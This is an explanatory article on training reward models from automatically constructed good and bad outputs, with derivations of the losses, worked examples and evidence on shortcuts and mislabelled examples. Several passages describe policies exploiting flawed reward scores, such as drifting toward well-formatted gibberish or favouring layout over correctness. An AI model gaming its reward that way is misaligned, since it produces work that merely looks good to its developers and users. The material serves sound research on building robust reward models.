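# Training reward models on automatically constructed correct and incorrect outputs

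## Reward models and the case for machine-made training pairs

A reward model is a trained model that scores how good an AI system's output is, whether that output is a written answer, an image or a video of a robot at work. Developers use the score to train the system. Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, in which people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so researchers working on language models, image generators and robots have looked for ways to make the training examples automatically. A program builds some outputs to be good and others to be bad, and the reward model learns to tell them apart.

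### The policy and its reward

A language model that answers school maths questions might be given this one: "Maya buys 7 packs of 12 pencils and gives 15 pencils away. How many does she have left?" The right answer is 69. The model writes its working one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks the next one at random according to those probabilities, so ten runs on the same question can produce ten different texts. Six of the ten might end in 69, while another subtracts 15 from 84 and gets 79, and another adds 7 and 12 instead of multiplying them.

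In this setting the model is called the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*).

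Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the choices that earned points become more frequent, until the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone programming that rule.

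For the maths model an episode is one question and one complete answer, and the reward $R$ arrives once, at the end. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives to that answer and $b$ is a baseline, commonly the reward the policy can expect on average. Give a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and the baseline for the pencil question is 0.6. A correct answer gets a weight of 0.4, and the update makes its tokens more probable. A wrong answer gets −0.6, and its tokens become less probable. Nothing else in the update separates good answers from bad ones, so a mistake in $R$ goes straight into the policy.

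### Rules written by hand, and people comparing outputs

For the pencil question, $R$ could come from a few lines of code that compare the last number in the answer with 69. Lambert calls training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is now a regular stage in building language models that reason. But the code needs an answer key, and it gives full marks to any nonsense that ends in 69. It also can't distinguish a clear explanation from a muddled one, and a clear explanation is a good part of what a pupil would want from the model.

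Where no answer key exists, a builder can try to write some other rule, but in robotics this has required special equipment just to detect success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier teams had installed: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion-capture systems to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Each new task called for new instruments, which are not available outside the laboratory. Singh, Yang and colleagues observed that users can often judge whether an outcome is a success more easily than they can write a program to do so. But a training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far too many for anyone to label, so they trained a classifier on images of completed tasks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that real-world robot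 learning still relied either on people to label each attempt or on brittle reward functions that engineers tune through long trial and error.

The problem takes a different form for image generators, because no single measure can identify a good picture. Developers instead measure several qualities separately and add up the scores. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) object in *Fake it till You Make it* that this takes a lot of engineering, that the sum may balance the qualities poorly, and that developers often still need a human study to check whether the total matches people's preferences.

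The alternative is to ask people from the start. A labeller sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. The reward model then learns a score $r$ for each output using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that output A beats output B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 2 points higher than B, it has an 88% chance of winning. The labeller's task is simple because it doesn't require explaining the choice or putting a number on it.

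Training reward models on human preferences takes many comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that, among image reward models, ImageReward used 137,000 expert comparisons, HPS v2 used 798,000 choices and PickScore used a million crowdsourced preferences. For text, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models, uses about a million preference pairs, so human labels for them would cost about a million dollars even at one dollar each.

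Human preference data is expensive, and it has other drawbacks. Lambert reports that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, and the data goes stale if a team can't start training on it immediately. The labels also reflect the labellers' biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and replies that agree with the user. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels usually cover outputs from only one generator, so a reward model trained on them is scoring unfamiliar outputs when it is used with another.

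### Labels that follow from how the example was made

A constructed label comes from how the example was made, so it needs neither a general rule for quality nor a person to choose. For example, one worked solution to the pencil question ends in 69. Changing the 84 in its second line to 74 and carrying the error through gives a final answer of 59. The original is a positive, a training example that stands for good output, and the altered copy is a negative, one that stands for bad output.

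Lambert gives two examples from language models. In maths, the preferred answer can be one that reaches the right result and the rejected answer one that does not. For instructions with a checkable constraint, a builder can prompt a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then prompt it again without that condition. Both poems go into the training set under the prompt with the condition, and the second is the rejected one because it breaks the condition. Lee and colleagues started from robot recordings that mostly show successes. They automatically produced 54,135 examples by pairing recordings with instructions the robot had not carried out and by cutting recordings short. Liu and colleagues use a few hundred chosen images as examples of good output and the generator's ordinary images as examples of bad output.

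Automatic construction can supply more training pairs than a project needs. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes reward models for tutors that respond to pupils' errors. The training pairs come from deliberately improving weak tutor replies and degrading good ones. One category, replies that contain a factual error or miss the pupil's mistake, yielded 52,540 pairs. After random downsampling, the whole training set had 11,346 pairs.

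Constructed labels are easy to confuse with labels from a judge model, which also substitute for human choices. To get a judge model's label, a builder shows a strong language model two finished answers and asks which is better. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts with 155,577 human votes on pairs of chatbot replies. A second dataset keeps every prompt and reply but replaces each vote with a judge model's verdict. In both datasets, the label is an opinion about the texts, formed after they were written. A constructed label doesn't depend on such an opinion, because the builder knows an answer is wrong from having put the error there. A program that compares a final number with an answer key also produces constructed labels, since it applies a fixed test and does not weigh one answer against another.

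In practice, a language model often writes the outputs, so the accuracy of the labels depends on whether the model follows its instructions. A model asked for a degraded reply may produce an acceptable one, which is then mislabelled as a negative.

The case for constructed labels over judge models rests more on the kind of error each makes than on price, since Lambert puts a judge's verdict at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while data from AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. He also cites work which found that language models are inconsistent evaluators and favour their own answers over those of other models. A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's biases, and more data does not remove them. Constructed labels avoid those particular biases but can have their own, because the procedure that makes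 the bad examples may leave the same traces in all of them.

### What the score is for, and how people test it

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The maths model is right six times in ten, so if its attempts are independent, at least one of four is correct with probability $1 - 0.4^4$, or about 97%. A perfect reward model would therefore raise accuracy from 60% to about 97%, while one that scored at random would leave it at 60%. This makes best-of-N an easy way to test whether the scores carry any information.

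Reinforcement learning puts far more strain on the reward model, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction the score rewards. Patel describes how this could go wrong with a reward model trained only on pairs of good answers that differ in formatting. Such a model learns to score formatting and can give high scores to well-formatted gibberish, so a policy trained on those scores drifts towards gibberish. Reaching high scores through outputs that the reward model wrongly rates as good is usually called exploitation.

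The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the policy's starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. In common practice, as Patel explains, the trainer subtracts the logarithm directly from the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain answer as it was at the start, that answer loses about 0.23 from its score. The penalty does nothing to correct a faulty reward model. It limits how far the policy can travel on the strength of one.

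Reward models can also be tested without a policy, on benchmarks of response pairs with a known winner. The first such benchmark for reward models was RewardBench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes each item as an instruction with a preferred response and an inferior one. There are 350 items for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat, 1,431 for safety and 740 for reasoning. Accuracy is the share of items on which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. The best reward models now do very well on parts of the benchmark, such as the ordinary chat items, where *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 95.3%. The successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 cases. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) notes that most of them compare one preferred response with three rejected ones, which lowers the chance of guessing the winner to one in four.

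A reward model trained on constructed pairs can be evaluated on the same tests, and it probably should be tested on something harder than more pairs of the same kind. The tutoring project trained on improved and degraded replies but sensibly kept a separate test set of human preferences, because it aimed to capture human preference. Agreement was 0.93 on the 57 pairs that more than one annotator labelled, so the test set seems fairly reliable, although 57 pairs is not many.

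### The builder's decisions

Someone who wants a reward model for the maths policy but has no budget for labellers must first choose a loss. The loss can classify each answer separately as positive or negative, or it can compare two answers to the same question, and the resulting scores mean different things. The builder then chooses the positives, which might be textbook solutions or the policy's own correct attempts. There are more options for the negatives, which can be correct solutions to other questions, good solutions with an error inserted, or the policy's real failures. After training, the builder has to check the scores against people's judgement, then decide whether to use them for picking among samples or for reinforcement learning, and whether to make new negatives as the policy changes.

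These choices all affect whether a reward model that can tell constructed good outputs from constructed bad ones has learned to judge quality. Suppose the positives are textbook solutions and the negatives are the policy's wrong attempts. The two sets differ in correctness, but they also differ in tone, layout and length, any of which may be easier to learn than arithmetic. A feature that separates the sets without making an answer better is a shortcut. A reward model that relies on one could score perfectly on fresh pairs from the same sources and still prefer a wrong answer in a textbook style to a right one in plain words. Lambert's goldfish poems are a small example. He remarks that the poem written without the condition was also the weaker poem, so a reward model could learn to rank that pair correctly without attending to the letter g.

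## Choosing the loss and seeing what the score measures

The loss is the number that training tries to minimize. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy for classifying outputs one at a time and the Bradley-Terry loss for comparing two outputs. Under both, the scores depend heavily on which negatives the builder picked, and this dependence can be derived exactly with a little algebra.

### Labels on single outputs and labels on pairs

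Lambert describes the usual way to build the reward model itself. The builder takes a language model and adds a small linear layer, which converts the model's final hidden state (the numbers it has computed by the end of the text) into a single score $s$. Binary cross-entropy treats $\sigma(s)$ as the probability that the output is a positive. With a label $y$ of 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, the loss is

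$$\ell_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\,y \log \sigma(s) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\,\right].$$

Suppose the correct solution to the pencil question, ending in 69, scores 1.5, and the copy with the planted error, ending in 59, scores 0.5. The correct solution gets a probability of $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, so its loss is $-\ln 0.82 = 0.20$. The faulty copy gets 0.62 when it should be near 0, so its loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.62) = 0.97$. Training therefore mostly pushes the faulty copy's score down.

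The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between the two scores:

$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{pos}} - r_{\text{neg}}).$$

The difference here is 1, so the model gives the correct solution a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$.

This second loss is binary cross-entropy with a pair as the example. Put the two outputs in random order, call them A and B, and let $z$ be 1 if A is the positive and 0 if B is. A classifier that uses $r_A - r_B$ as its score has the loss

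$$-\left[\,z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-z)\log\left(1-\sigma(r_A - r_B)\right)\right].$$

Since $1 - \sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, the second term equals $\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$. Whichever output is the positive, the loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{pos}} - r_{\text{neg}})$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the idea back to 1973, when a statistician modelled each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of its features. This makes the method ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two competitors' features.

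Adding 3 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.31. The binary cross-entropy loss falls to 0.01 on the correct solution but rises to 3.53 on the faulty copy, because the model now assigns a probability of about 0.97 that the faulty copy is correct.

### When a level matters and when a difference is enough

Single labels suit tasks where each output has to be good or bad by itself. When a robot moves an object into a bin, for example, each camera image either shows the finished job or doesn't. *SERL* (Luo, Hu et al., 2024), a software package for training real robots, lets users supply a classifier that estimates the probability $p$ of success from the image, and uses $\log p$ as the reward. Single labels also suit data that has no natural pairs. The good images that Liu and colleagues chose and the ordinary images from their generator come from different prompts, so there is no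 reason to pair them. A label can also be a fraction, for instance when a robot stops halfway through a task.

A pairwise loss suits cases where two outputs answer the same prompt and an absolute threshold for quality is hard to set. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a scorer on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from a stronger model and one from a smaller model. Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its difficulty, cancels out of the difference between the two scores.

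The drawback is that the scores have no zero point. If every candidate is bad, best-of-N still returns the highest-scoring one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested this on a task of writing text with a given sentiment. Raising N from 1 to 32 more than doubled how often best-of-N returned an unacceptable answer. They then let labellers reject every candidate and fixed the score of rejection at zero, so that a positive score means the answer is acceptable. Combined with stopping once an acceptable answer turned up, this cut such failures by 70%.

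A builder can also train a classifier on paired data instead of using the paired loss. Sun and colleagues treat the winner of each comparison as a positive and the loser as a negative, and use the classifier's score as the reward. They ran more than 12,000 set-ups with six language models and found this a workable alternative. They also point out that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require both outputs to answer the same prompt. Comparing outputs across prompts would put their scores on a common scale, but the builder would need to be confident that a good answer to one question is better than a poor answer to another.

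### What the best classifier computes

Fix a prompt, and let $p_+(o)$ be the probability that a positive is the output $o$ and $p_-(o)$ the probability that a negative is. Let $m$ be the fraction of training examples that are positives. If the classifier gives $o$ a probability $u$ of being a positive, the contribution of $o$ to the average loss is

$$f(u) = -a \log u - b \log(1-u), \qquad a = m\,p_+(o), \quad b = (1-m)\,p_-(o).$$

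A classifier with no limit on its flexibility can choose $u$ separately for every output, so each term can reach its own minimum. Setting the derivative $-a/u + b/(1-u)$ to zero gives $u = a/(a+b)$. The score is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, which equals $\log(a/b)$. Written out, that is

$$s^*(o) = \log\frac{p_+(o)}{p_-(o)} + \log\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The first term is the log density ratio. An output scores high if it is much more common among the positives than among the negatives. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same output-by-output argument and credits it to the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish real data from a generator's output. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) includes the second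 term, which comes from the proportions of positives and negatives and is zero when there are equal numbers of each.

Suppose a certain answer makes up 6% of the positives and 2% of the negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.75 and a score of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. With three negatives for every positive, the probability falls to 0.5 and the score to 0. The answer is no worse and the ranking hasn't changed, but a threshold at zero now divides the ranking at a different point. Rho and Lee give a similar formula for their own scores and advise against rebalancing the data for this reason.

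Even with an equal mix of positives and negatives, a score above zero means only that the output is more typical of the positives than of the negatives. It means "acceptable" only to the extent that the negatives represent the unacceptable outputs. If the positives answer easy questions and the negatives hard ones, a classifier given the question will also score outputs higher when the question looks easy.

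### When pairs give the same score

The Bradley-Terry loss has the same optimum, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the builder draws the positive and the negative independently. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove it by taking two possible outputs, $i$ and $j$, at a time. Output $i$ appears as the positive against $j$ with probability $p_+(i)\,p_-(j)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p_+(j)\,p_-(i)$. With $d = r_i - r_j$, these pairs contribute

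$$p_+(i)\,p_-(j)\log(1+e^{-d}) + p_+(j)\,p_-(i)\log(1+e^{d}).$$

This is smallest when $e^d$ equals the ratio of the two probabilities, that is, when

$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p_+(i)}{p_-(i)} - \log\frac{p_+(j)}{p_-(j)}.$$

The score $r_i = \log\frac{p_+(i)}{p_-(i)} + c$ satisfies this for every pair at once, so it minimises the whole loss. The constant $c$ can differ between prompts, but this is harmless in reinforcement learning with a baseline for each prompt, because subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes $c$.

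Ma and colleagues add an example with two possible answers, A and B. The positives are 80% A and 20% B, and the negatives are 20% A and 80% B. The score gap between A and B is $\ln 16$, or 2.77. Changing the negatives to 35% A and 65% B shrinks the gap to 2.01, even though the positives stay the same.

Both results assume that the classifier has unlimited data and no restriction on its form, and that every output has some chance of appearing among both the positives and the negatives. An output that appears only among the negatives has an ideal score of minus infinity. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that a restricted classifier limits how far its score can be read as a density ratio in practice, so the formula is best treated as the target of training.

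### Edited copies

Many constructed negatives are not independent of their positives. The faulty pencil solution exists only because somebody changed the 84 in a particular correct solution to 74. Let $e(j \mid i)$ be the probability that the editing procedure turns output $i$ into output $j$. The pair with $i$ as the positive and $j$ as the negative now has probability $p_+(i)\,e(j \mid i)$, and the same minimisation gives

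$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p_+(i)\,e(j \mid i)}{p_+(j)\,e(i \mid j)}.$$

Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) derived this formula in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* to estimate how probable each data point is by learning to tell it from a perturbed copy. If edits are equally likely in both directions, the $e$ terms cancel and the score is $\log p_+$ plus a constant, so it does not depend on the distribution of the negatives.

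The example with A and B shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the editor always turns A into B and B into A. The negatives are then 20% A and 80% B, as in the first version of the example, and pairing them with the positives independently would give a gap of 2.77. If each positive is instead paired with its own edited copy, A beats B in 80% of pairs and loses in 20%, so the same positives and negatives give a gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

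An editor that plants errors turns right answers into wrong ones and never the reverse, so $e(i \mid j)$ is zero and no finite score gap is large enough to minimise the loss. If the edit also keeps the layout, each correct solution is paired only with a faulty one in the same layout. The data then contains no information about how a solution in numbered steps should score against one in plain prose. A builder may want this, since layout can't become a shortcut, but the score no longer estimates a density ratio.

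Binary cross-entropy avoids this problem because each term in the loss involves only one output. The average loss depends only on how often each output occurs as a positive and as a negative, so training on edited copies still gives the log density ratio, with $p_-$ as the distribution of the edited copies.

### A wrong answer that wins

The formula predicts what a reward model will prefer before training. For example, the positives might be correct 95% of the time and use a step-by-step layout 90% of the time, while the negatives come from a weaker model that is correct 40% of the time and uses the layout 10% of the time. If correctness and layout are independent within each set, the log density ratio is the sum of one term for each feature. Being correct contributes $\ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87$, and being wrong contributes $\ln(0.05/0.60) = -2.48$. Using the layout contributes $\ln(0.90/0.10)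 = 2.20$, and not using it contributes $-2.20$.

If the builder instead finds negatives that are wrong just as often but also use the layout 90% of the time, the layout contributes $\ln 1 = 0$ and the scores change as follows.

| Answer | Negatives use the layout 10% of the time | Negatives use the layout 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the layout | 3.06 | 0.87 |
| Correct, plain | −1.33 | 0.87 |
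| Wrong, with the layout | −0.29 | −2.48 |
| Wrong, plain | −4.68 | −2.48 |

In the first column, a wrong answer with the layout scores higher than a correct plain one, because switching from plain to laid out adds 4.39 points and switching from wrong to correct adds 3.35. Even a classifier that minimised the loss perfectly would give these scores, because the layout is the better clue in this data.

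The usual check, accuracy on constructed pairs, would miss the problem because the first reward model is worse but scores much higher. On fresh examples from the same sources, it ranks a positive above a negative about 95% of the time, counting a tie as half. The second does so only 77.5% of the time on its own fresh examples, because the weaker model that supplies its negatives is often right and the layout no longer shows which output is the positive.

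### What a policy learns from the score

Consider now a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this objective. Setting the derivative for each output's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $\log \pi(o) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(o) + r(o)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

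$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,\exp\left(r(o)/\beta\right).$$

When $\beta$ is 1 and $r$ is the log density ratio, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the new policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,p_+(o)/p_-(o)$. If the negatives are the policy's own outputs, $p_-$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two cancel, and the new policy is the distribution of the positives. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses this fact to improve image generators, with real photographs as positives and the generator's own images as negatives. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) starts from the policies instead and defines a reward by how a target policy differs from the initial one.

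The cancellation works on the numbers above. If the policy is the weaker model itself, its odds of using the layout are 1 to 9. The score multiplies those odds by 81 to give 9 to 1, or 90%, the same as among the positives. The policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 95% in the same way.

But suppose the negatives come from the weaker model, and the policy is a different model that already uses the layout in 90% of its answers. Training raises its odds of using the layout from 9:1 to 729:1, so plain answers fall from one in ten to about one in 730. The reward model is then rewarding a layout that this policy already used in most of its answers before training.

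In this example the overshoot only reduces variety, because the policy can combine correctness with any layout, and a correct answer with the layout scores highest. The harm is greater on a question where the policy can't combine them. If it gives a correct plain answer half the time and a wrong answer with the layout the other half, training on the scores in the first column cuts its accuracy from 50% to 26%, while training on those in the second raises it to 97%.

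The version of the score used as the reward in reinforcement learning also matters. Liu and colleagues use the probability $\sigma(s)$, Luo and colleagues use $\log\sigma(s)$, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues use $s$ itself. All three rank outputs identically, so best-of-N picks the same output with any of them, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes for the logarithm. But they have different effects in training. Two good outputs with $s$ of 3 and 6 differ by 3 points on the raw score, but by less than 0.05 on either of the others. Only the raw score gives the exact result above.

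In practice, the theoretical penalty weight of 1 isn't always the best. Beltran-Velez and colleagues measured how far generated images lay from real ones in the feature space of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. The distance was smallest with weights between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.05 the images became less varied, and at 0.025 the generator collapsed onto whatever the classifier scored highest. Even at 0.1 it collapsed unless they added a term that smoothed the classifier. They suggest that a stronger reward helps optimisation, which is plausible because a training run of limited length stops well short of the ideal policy. But a weaker penalty also amplifies every error in the score.

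### Easy negatives teach shortcuts

A negative is easy if something obvious separates it from the positives, and training on it does little to teach the classifier subtler differences. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confident wording and stock phrases among the usual shortcuts in reward models.

The closest real counterpart to the layout example is *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained six language models of seven or eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using pairs built from 10,000 prompts. In one version, the positive was always an answer from the stronger model GPT-4o, and the negative was always the trained model's own answer. In another, the trained model wrote both answers, and an existing reward model picked the better and the worse. When the models were tested with a standard set of attacks meant to provoke harmful answers,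 pairs with a stronger model's answer as the positive gave the worst safety results, and pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the best.

The training curves suggest why. With GPT-4o's answers as positives, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the two sides by a wide margin. The models seem to have learned what GPT-4o's prose looks like. The two kinds of data gave nearly the same results on general tests of knowledge and common sense, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the problem. However, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and has no separate reward model, so their evidence is more about the pairs than about any particular scorer.

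The image experiments give more direct evidence about separate scorers. Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared four classifiers as rewards for the same image generator. A large network that they trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on held-out images but gave the worst reward of the four. They argue that a classifier with free access to the images can tell real from generated ones by artefacts that have nothing to do with how good an image is.

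They solved this by freezing DINOv2 and training only a linear layer on its features, which limited the score to differences that those features capture. The distance from real images, measured in DINOv2's feature space, fell from 159 to 58 with this classifier, but only to 151 when the features came from InceptionV3, an older network trained only to name objects.

Another approach is to add examples that make the shortcut useless. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature and labels them as ties. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a tie counts as half a win for each side,

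$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$. A correct solution with the layout, paired as a tie with the same solution without it, would pull the 4.39 points for layout towards zero. The builder has to know which feature to neutralise, however, and some are hard to guess. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features in RewardBench 2. In the items that test whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest clues were structural features, such as length and list items. The search found no usable clue in the items about following precise instructions, though it could have missed features that it had no way to express.

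### Hard negatives and the risk of wrong labels

A hard negative is a bad output that closely resembles a good one. Ceylan and Gutmann tested whether such close resemblance helps, using artificial data whose points lay near a ring. One method drew its negatives from a broad cloud with the same centre and spread as the data. Most of them fell inside the ring, where real points hardly ever lie, so learning to tell them from real points taught the model little. The other method made each negative by moving a real point slightly, and its estimation error was about a tenth as large.

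Negatives can also be too similar to the positives. Ceylan and Gutmann found that nearly identical ones gave only a weak training signal. If the two are identical, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\log 2$ whatever score the model gives them.

The more serious problem is that an output similar to a good one may also be good. Suppose a program prompts a language model to insert an error into the pencil solution, and the model replaces "84 − 15 = 69" with "84 − 10 − 5 = 69". The edited solution is still correct but is labeled negative. Since the two solutions don't differ in correctness, the reward model can only learn from the pair to recognize the language model's edits.

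Human labels have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator finds it harder to pick the better of two responses that are close in quality. In their model of one annotator comparing two responses from the same language model, 67.5% of labels are correct when the responses vary little in quality, and 84.3% are correct when the variance is ten times as large.

Negatives that are too easy teach the reward model shortcuts, but ones that are too hard are more often mislabelled. One way to limit both problems is to use negatives that match the correct outputs in layout but are clearly wrong, as in the second column of the table. This requires knowing that the answers are wrong, which is easy to check for arithmetic and much harder for an essay.

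### What mislabelled examples do to each loss

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the negatives are really good outputs of the same kinds as the positives. The ideal score under binary cross-entropy, with an equal class mix, becomes

$$s^*(o) = \log\frac{p_+(o)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_-(o) + \varepsilon\,p_+(o)}.$$

This score can't exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.30 when a tenth of the negatives are mislabelled. The ranking stays the same, but the scores of the best outputs are squeezed together near the limit. With correctly labelled negatives, an output ten times as common among the true positives as among the true negatives would score 2.30, and one a hundred times as common would score 4.61. With a tenth of the negatives mislabelled, they score 1.66 and 2.22, so the gap shrinks from 2.30 to 0.56. The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same compressed gaps if the builder pairs the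 outputs independently.

Errors do more damage when they fall on one kind of good output. An answer key that accepts "69" but not "sixty-nine" puts every answer spelled out in words among the negatives. If such answers are 1% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, the spelling alone lowers an answer's score by $\ln 5$, or 1.61 points, and a policy trained on the score will learn to avoid spelling out its answers.

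A pair can also be reversed, for example when a model asked to worsen a reply accidentally improves it. If the better output should always win but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, the score gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This gap is 2.94 with 5% of labels reversed and 1.10 with 25%. The better output still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

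*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when training on pairs of outputs, it doesn't matter if label errors favour one position. Swapping the two outputs flips the label, so errors that only affect pairs labelled "second is better" have the same effect on the loss as a smaller rate of errors spread evenly. Binary cross-entropy on single outputs has no such symmetry, and a mislabelled negative always pushes a good output's score down.

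They also propose replacing the logarithm with a loss that satisfies $\ell(d) + \ell(-d) = K$ for some constant $K$. The sigmoid loss $\sigma(-d)$ is an example, with $K = 1$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed at random, the average loss on the noisy data is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(d)] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(-d)] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(d)] + \varepsilon K,$$

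so whatever minimises it also minimises the loss on clean data. A reversed pair costs at most 1 under the sigmoid loss. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed pair on which the model was confident by 5 points costs about 5, and a handful of them can dominate a batch.

This robustness has a drawback, because minimising the sigmoid loss shows which output is better but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for training with a KL penalty to improve the policy. It is also enough for best-of-N. But the result that the policy becomes the distribution of the positives requires the actual log density ratio, which the sigmoid loss doesn't provide. The robustness guarantee also assumes that close pairs are as likely to have reversed labels as obvious ones. This is unlikely to hold for hard negatives, because labelling errors are concentrated in the closest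 pairs.

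## Choosing outputs to stand for good work

The positives supply the numerator of the log density ratio, so the builder can choose a source of good outputs without having to define quality. Common sources rest on quite different assumptions.

### Where positives come from

The most direct source is an answer key or a set of software tests. The builder runs the maths policy many times on the pencil question and keeps the solutions that end in 69. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes AIRL-S, which trains a reward model on reasoning that reached a correct answer and combines its score with a plain reward for correctness. Filtering by final answer assumes that a right answer comes from sound working. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a policy that works out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 55% of the time, so 27% of the solutions that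 pass the filter are lucky guesses. Also, only a limited subset of tasks has an answer that a program can check, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

For the other tasks, a builder can use demonstrations, which are answers that experts have already written. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives as examples the diagnoses in patients' records and conversations between support agents and customers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell experts' answers from the policy's, so the policy can learn to reason on questions that can't be checked automatically.

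When demonstrations are the positives, the obvious shortcut for a reward model is to recognise who wrote an answer instead of judging its quality. To reduce this risk, Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then used the fine-tuned model's answers as positives and the original model's answers as negatives. The two versions write in mostly the same way, so the author is harder to recognise. However, the positives are now imitations of the demonstrations, and their quality is limited by what the fine-tuned model can produce.

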